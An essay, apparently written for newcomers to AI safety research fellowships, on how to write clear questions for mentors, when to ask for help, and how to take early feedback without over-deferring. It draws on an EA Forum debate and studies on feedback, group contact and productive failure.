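A good question gives the other person enough information to answer without asking follow-up questions. For a problem with an experiment, this usually means what the newcomer wanted to find out, what they tried, what they expected, and what happened. What they expected is the easiest part to leave out and often the most useful. A mentor who reads "The score was 50%" can't tell whether that is good or bad, but "I expected 90% and got 50%" shows that something is wrong, and the mentor may also see that 90%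 was never realistic.

Suppose that the fellow who is studying the end-of-message marker has run a new test. The fellow took the model's internal state at the marker in one message and copied it into another, to see whether the reply would change topic. It didn't. The fellow could write, "My copying experiment isn't working, any ideas?" The mentor would then have to ask four or five questions, perhaps over two days. A better message would be:

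> I want to know whether the end-of-message marker carries the topic of the message. I copied the internal state at the marker from a message about cooking into one about tax, at layer 12. I expected replies to drift towards cooking, but in all 50 pairs they stayed on tax. Layers 8 and 16 gave the same result. My best guess is that the model reads the topic from the earlier words, not the marker. It could also be a bug, and I'm not sure how to tell. What would you check first? I've spent an hour on this. I'll work on the second dataset until tomorrow lunchtime, then go through the copying code line by line if I haven't heard from you. The script and ten sample replies are linked.

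The mentor can answer this in two sentences: "Copy the state at every position in the message, using messages of the same length. If the replies still stay on tax, it's a bug." The fellow gets a test that separates the two explanations and learns to look for a similar check next time. By asking this way, the fellow also admits exactly what they don't know, which is how to tell a real null result from broken code. A vaguer question would have hidden that gap, which matters more than this particular experiment.

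The last paragraph means that the fellow isn't idle while waiting, and the mentor knows there is no emergency. If the mentor thinks going through the code would waste a day, they know when to step in. The 2026 fellow adds that mentors are often unavailable and then have short patches of free time, so it helps to respond quickly when one replies on Slack. A follow-up question sent right away may get an answer in two minutes instead of the next day.

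The fellow should also set a time limit before starting to work on a problem alone. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a newcomer can eventually solve 70% of the problems they run into, and these take half an hour on average. They can't solve the other 30% without help. If the chance of solving a solvable problem in the next minute stays constant, then after t hours without success, the chance that the problem is one they can't solve alone is

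0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e^(−2t))

| Time spent without success | Chance that they need help |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 30 minutes | 54% |
| 1 hour | 76% |
| 2 hours | 96% |

These inputs are invented, and some problems take a good researcher days. But a newcomer who has been stuck for two hours may feel they have spent too long on the problem to stop, even though the time spent is good evidence that they should ask. An hour is a reasonable limit for a bug or a confusing plot. If a mentor takes two days to reply, it makes sense to send the question sooner and work on something else. If the newcomer solves the problem first, they can send a second message saying so.

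Some questions don't need a detailed message. A newcomer who wants to know what an abbreviation means can ask in one line, and a compulsory template would make asking more work. Other newcomers are too confused to write a specific question yet. They could ask a peer or research manager for ten minutes to talk through what they did, or tell the mentor, "I can't work out what my question is. Can I show you my screen?" A mentor can make this easier by saying on the first day that such requests are fine.

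An AI assistant can help newcomers work out what to ask. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people solving programming problems to examine what they don't understand and turn it into a specific question. The tool got them to do this, and there was preliminary evidence that they remembered the material better afterwards. A fellow could get some of the same benefit by telling an ordinary assistant to ask questions about the problem, without solving it, until the fellow can describe it in a short paragraph, which could then go to the mentor.

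Newcomers should also write down the answers they get. The 2026 fellow kept making the same errors in setting up experiments, had to rerun otherwise sound work, and regretted not keeping a log of mistakes. A log would also keep newcomers from asking the same question repeatedly, which is probably one of the few ways basic questions irritate a patient mentor.

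## When early feedback does harm

Early feedback can do harm on questions that are more a matter of judgement, such as whether an idea is good or which project to choose. The person asked may be wrong, or the newcomer may stop thinking about the question once someone senior has given an opinion. Newcomers lose little by asking basic questions, because most of those have a right answer.

An argument about this broke out in the comments on an EA Forum post advising early-career researchers. The post's author was finishing a PhD in AI governance and had spent about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The author compares a new researcher to a startup founder, who should test a crude version of the product, listen to customers and change course quickly. The author estimates that 80–100% of newcomers' project ideas are bad, and so advises them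 to write down at least ten, ask someone senior to rank the best few, and take it very seriously when a senior person becomes curious about one.

This worked well for the author, whose most successful paper grew out of a casual meeting remark that a colleague called really interesting and original. But colleagues were lukewarm about an early, underdeveloped version of another idea, about how AI companies could give people controlled access to their models. The author kept working on it, and people got excited when they saw the first draft and more so after a talk. A newcomer who followed the author's own advice might have dropped the idea.

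### The case against asking early

One commenter thought the advice would help many people, especially in AI governance, where senior researchers can divide a large problem into smaller ones and hand them out, but that it seemed designed largely to win senior researchers' attention. The commenter believed the best early-career work in AI safety came from people who followed their curiosity, reasoned from first principles and ignored authority, and cited the paper that introduced mesa-optimisers (AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training) and several posts by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The commenter also estimated that about 20% of the students at ESPR, a selective summer programme, already had generally good ideas at school or in their first year of university.

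The commenter worried mainly about deference, or adopting a senior person's judgement in place of one's own. Most people can retrain their intuitions a great deal in about three years. If nobody is an expert on a newcomer's question, the newcomer may drift towards a related one that has supervisors and PhD programmes. The original question may have been better, but by then the newcomer has learned to see it as naive. A survey wouldn't reveal the loss, because the people who had lost most would say that their judgement had matured.

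The commenter gave an example from physics. For decades, students curious about the foundations of quantum mechanics heard that it was a bad topic and that they should "shut up and calculate". The commenter suspects that physicists could otherwise have discovered much of quantum information theory far sooner.

Another commenter recalled an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told beginners to trust their intuitions, reasoning that those with bad intuitions wouldn't become good researchers anyway. The commenter was suspicious of this advice because Hinton's early bet on neural networks had paid off, and people whose bets fail don't give such interviews. But a few people with unusually good judgement may account for much of a field's progress. Advice that improves the average newcomer could still do harm if it makes those few more cautious.

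Early feedback may be more likely to do harm in AI safety than in most fields. Senior researchers disagree about which problems matter, and nobody has yet built the systems that would show who is right. An experienced, confident mentor can therefore be wrong for years without finding out. Fellowships also give mentors influence over extensions and references, so newcomers have a practical reason to agree with them.

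Showing work early can also lose a reader for later drafts. According to the startup advice, a busy, important person will read a piece only if it is good enough, and a draft below that standard has very little value. A newcomer who sends that person a confused draft in week three may not get a second reading in week ten. The advice is therefore to show drafts to a few people and then set the drafts aside for a week, after which writers can often see for themselves what is wrong.

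### Listening for a few years

The main reply came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose *FAQ* (2021) gives career advice to people entering the field. He thought that more than 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley had bad ideas, although the programme is very selective. He put the figure at probably over 80% even when giving more weight to the students who later did best. He argued that newcomers' ideas are weak because they don't know the existing work, misunderstand the field's goals or lack hands-on experience. Talking to someone who has this knowledge can make up for these gaps, but cleverness rarely does.

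Shah also disputed the examples. As he understood it, the junior researchers on the mesa-optimiser paper had talked a lot with more senior ones while writing it, and Wentworth may not have been junior when he wrote his posts.

These percentages are one person's impressions. The first commenter also pointed out that people's ideas can improve later even if they were wrong to defer earlier. A better test would be to ask graduates whether they wish they had spent more of their time on senior people's ideas. Shah agreed that this was closer to the right question. He added that many students stay too deferential throughout their PhD and might rightly regret it, but that this wouldn't show that first-years should ignore their advisers.

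He himself thinks newcomers should defer on their choice of project for about three years and then trust themselves. He very rarely sees a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's, but has seen it more often from the fourth year on. He doesn't think researchers should defer in general, because someone who wants to extend human knowledge needs a detailed understanding of their own.

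An example in his guide seems to contradict this. An expert, Alice, tells a newcomer, Bob, that making neural networks robust is probably the most valuable thing to work on. Shah wants Bob to work out for himself how robustness would reduce the risk from AI, and to choose another topic if he concludes that it is better. When a commenter asked about the inconsistency, Shah answered that Alice had given Bob only about five minutes, whereas the startup advice assumed hours of feedback from senior people. He would advise against taking an idea from a senior researcher and working on it without further feedback from them.

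The lukewarm reception of the access idea is easier to interpret with some invented numbers. Suppose that one in ten of a newcomer's ideas is good, and half of an experienced researcher's. A senior colleague who hears a clear explanation warms to 70% of good ideas and 15% of bad ones. From a rough two-sentence pitch, the same colleague can barely tell them apart, and warms to 40% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an idea is good is:

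| Whose idea | Before asking | After a cool response to a rough pitch | After a cool response to a clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Experienced researcher | 50% | 43% | 26% |

An unenthusiastic response to a rough pitch is weak evidence that the idea is bad, whoever pitched it. A newcomer's idea is probably bad, but that was already likely before the conversation. The author was more experienced by the time of the access paper, and gave this as the reason for having more faith in the idea.

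By a rough estimate from the table, if 100 newcomers drop an unusual idea after a cool response to a rough pitch, the field also loses about eight good ideas. If each newcomer first ran a quick week-long test, that would take 100 weeks of junior researchers' time, about two working years, for a chance to save those eight. That seems worthwhile for the field but is less attractive to a fellow, who would give up one week of a twelve-week programme for an idea with an 8% chance of being good. A programme that wants unusual ideas may therefore have to set the week aside itself.

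### Feedback that lowers performance

The best-known evidence that feedback can do harm comes from psychology, so applying it to research fellowships is an extrapolation. *Feedback Interventions*, by Kluger and DeNisi, summarises their 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. The meta-analysis combined 607 comparisons (23,663 observations) between people who were told how well they were doing a task and people who weren't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so the typical person who received it did better than about two-thirds of those who didn't. But it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons.

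The 1996 analysis found that sampling error couldn't explain the negative results. If the effects followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.41 and a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average benefit. The average is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular kind of feedback will help.

Kluger and DeNisi argue that people act on the gap between their performance and a goal, but only if they are paying attention to it. Feedback can direct their attention to the task or to themselves. People who are thinking about themselves have less capacity left for the task, and their emotions may interfere. Feedback containing praise or destructive criticism produced smaller gains than feedback without either, while good and bad news about performance had similar effects on average. A fellow would much rather hear "You're clearly talented" than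 "the last-word control is missing", but the second may therefore be the better comment on a plot.

The gains from feedback were also smaller on complex or unfamiliar tasks. Kluger and DeNisi call it ironic that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from the typical kind. This complicates the advice that newcomers should ask for more feedback, since their work is both complex and unfamiliar.

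They recommend giving feedback only alongside goals set beforehand, which keeps attention on the task. They also found that employees who wanted more feedback than they got often lacked clear goals. A fellow who keeps asking "is this all right?" may need to agree with their mentor on what question this week's experiment should answer.

People's enthusiasm for feedback is poor evidence that it works. Kluger and DeNisi criticise an influential 1956 review for equating the two. The review also cited a device that immediately showed students whether their exam answers were right. The device improved learning in most cases, but the review left out its inventor's report that students learned less in some, including Russian vocabulary. The same caution applies to fellows' ratings of their research managers.

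The meta-analysis is a limited guide to mentoring. It covers information about how well someone performed, whereas a mentor usually adds something the newcomer didn't know, such as a better test or an earlier paper. People in a typical experiment also have a fixed task, but a newcomer may be working on the wrong one. A comment that keeps a newcomer from working for a month on a question somebody has already answered could help more than any change in how well they work. So the results are more useful for deciding how a mentor should phrase comments than whether a newcomer should ask for them.

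### Contact at intervals

In 2018, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer published an experiment on how often people should see one another's work. Participants in groups of three worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map, and tried to improve their routes over several rounds. The researchers randomly assigned the members of each group to see one another's routes in every round, in some rounds, or never.

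The groups in constant contact had better routes on average than the groups with no contact, but they found the best possible route less often because people copied a decent solution and explored less. The groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures, and their routes improved most when members saw one another's work after a period apart.

The researchers also found that letting people save and reload their own best route raised the average result and reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. So a newcomer working alone may also narrow the search by building every new experiment on the first one that worked.

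If this transfers to fellowships, it supports the usual practice of meeting weekly and working separately in between. It is a concern mainly for teams that share everything all day. Three fellows who want to explain the same odd result could each spend two days on a different approach before they compare notes. The earlier estimate of how often to check in included only the hours lost to wrong turns, not this harm from contact.

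The route puzzle differs from research, though. A computer can measure a route exactly, whereas two newcomers may both think that a flawed experiment is sound. The participants also saw other people's answers but had no expert to point out their mistakes. A mentor can point out a wrongly formatted dataset without taking away any of the fellow's ideas. Fellows could therefore report bugs and strange numbers every day and save discussion of the overall approach for the weekly meeting.

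### Struggling before being taught

In two randomised studies published in 2014, Manu Kapur tested whether students learn more if they try a problem before anyone explains it. Some students tried to solve mathematics problems that needed a concept they hadn't learned, and then had a lesson on it. Others had the lesson first. Both groups could carry out the procedure well afterwards, but those who tried the problems first understood the concept better and applied it better to new kinds of problem.

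Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in 2021 and found that students who solved problems before instruction did better, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, than those who were taught first. But younger children, and students learning general skills, did better with instruction first. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller found the same in 2020 for primary-school pupils learning about energy efficiency, who had to keep many connected pieces of information in mind at once.

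A newcomer can be in either position. A fellow who understands probes but can't see why this one scores 94% may learn a lot from an afternoon spent guessing why. Someone who is learning the codebase, the statistics and the field's vocabulary in the same week is more like Ashman's pupils, and probably needs an explanation first.

In these studies, students usually struggled for about a lesson before a teacher explained what they had missed. Applied to research, the finding supports making a short, deliberate attempt and then asking a question, not working alone for a month. It also matters what the newcomer is struggling with. An hour spent working out why a probe needs a control may help in every later project, but hunting for a misplaced file teaches hardly anything.

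### When to follow advice

Newcomers to empirical work can take advice readily because they will soon find out if it was bad. If a mentor thinks the end-of-message marker holds the topic of the message, a fellow can test that by the evening. In conceptual work, another person's opinion may be the only check for months, so a newcomer needs comments more but has less protection against wrong ones. One guide for people entering alignment research suggests that anyone working without a mentor choose research with fast feedback loops, and says that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or theorems. That rule is too strict for governance work, where researchers can test a recommendation by discussing it with an official who would have to apply it.

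A second adviser adds little unless the two reach their opinions separately. Suppose two mentors estimate how likely a project is to work, and their errors are equally large and unrelated. Averaging their estimates halves the variance of the error. If the second mentor has already heard the first's answer and their errors now have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only 10%. So asking both at the same group meeting may give little more information than asking one of them.

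The newcomer's own estimate is useful for the same reason. Even if its error variance is four times that of the mentor's estimate, averaging the two with 80% of the weight on the mentor's gives 20% less variance than the mentor's estimate alone. This works only if the newcomer made the estimate before hearing the mentor's, because an opinion formed afterwards adds nothing, even if the newcomer holds it strongly.

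It also matters whether the newcomer admires the adviser's work. One empirical researcher gave an interview about choosing projects and later added that people who don't like the researcher's own work should ignore the advice. The advice also assumed that some existing research agendas were promising and needed more people to carry them out, and the researcher called it the wrong approach for anyone who disagreed with that.

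In *Research Taste Exercises*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah writes that newcomers whose interests don't match their group's can move to a group that shares them, or adopt the group's interests for a while and try to show good judgement within them. He generally favours moving, once a person has thought hard about what they want and has something that actively excites them. Adopting the mentor's interests is probably safe in a fellowship of ten or twelve weeks, since the commenter who worried about losing taste was thinking of about three years, but it is riskier for doctoral students.

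### Deciding before asking

Newcomers can learn from a mentor's corrections without becoming deferential if they write down their own answer before asking for the mentor's. In the invented probe project, the fellow might write before a meeting: "I'd try a second dataset next. I think the mentor will ask for a larger model. I'm 80% sure the marker is special." If the mentor instead asks about the last word of the message, the fellow learns that they were overconfident and had forgotten about controls, which is more useful than just being told to "run it on the last word". If the fellow's predictions are right week after week, they can stop asking that sort of question and act on their own judgement.

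*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* recommends that readers be able to explain why they believe AI is dangerous without appealing to authority, and that they write down their own account of how things could go wrong. It also recommends knowing a leading researcher's views well enough to predict their answers to new questions. This doesn't require agreeing with the researcher, and a newcomer who can predict a mentor's objection can look for the point where they disagree.

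The same method works for choosing projects. Before showing a mentor ten ideas, a newcomer can privately pick the best three. One heuristic in Olah's post is to imagine that another group has just published the paper, and ask whether it would be exciting to read. The mentor then picks three without seeing the newcomer's choices. Two people choosing at random would agree on 0.9 ideas on average, and on two or more about 18% of the time, so one match isn't evidence of shared judgment and two aren't conclusive. Most of the conversation is best spent on the ideas they disagree about.

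When a mentor rejects a newcomer's idea, the newcomer should ask why. "Someone did this in 2024" and "you'd need a hundred times more computing power" are facts the newcomer can check and then accept. "I don't find it interesting" is a judgement that deserves some weight, but the newcomer could still test the idea for a week, having agreed in advance what result would end the project. Mentors can help by asking for the newcomer's opinion before giving their own, and by letting the most junior person speak first in group meetings.

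Newcomers can also keep a dated note of the question that brought them into the field and reread it every six months. Shah finds it hard to imagine how people lose such a question, but accepts that some discover it was confused while others absorb the surrounding culture and forget it. Someone who can write a paragraph on why the old question was a mistake has probably learned something. If they can't, they could raise the question at their next meeting.
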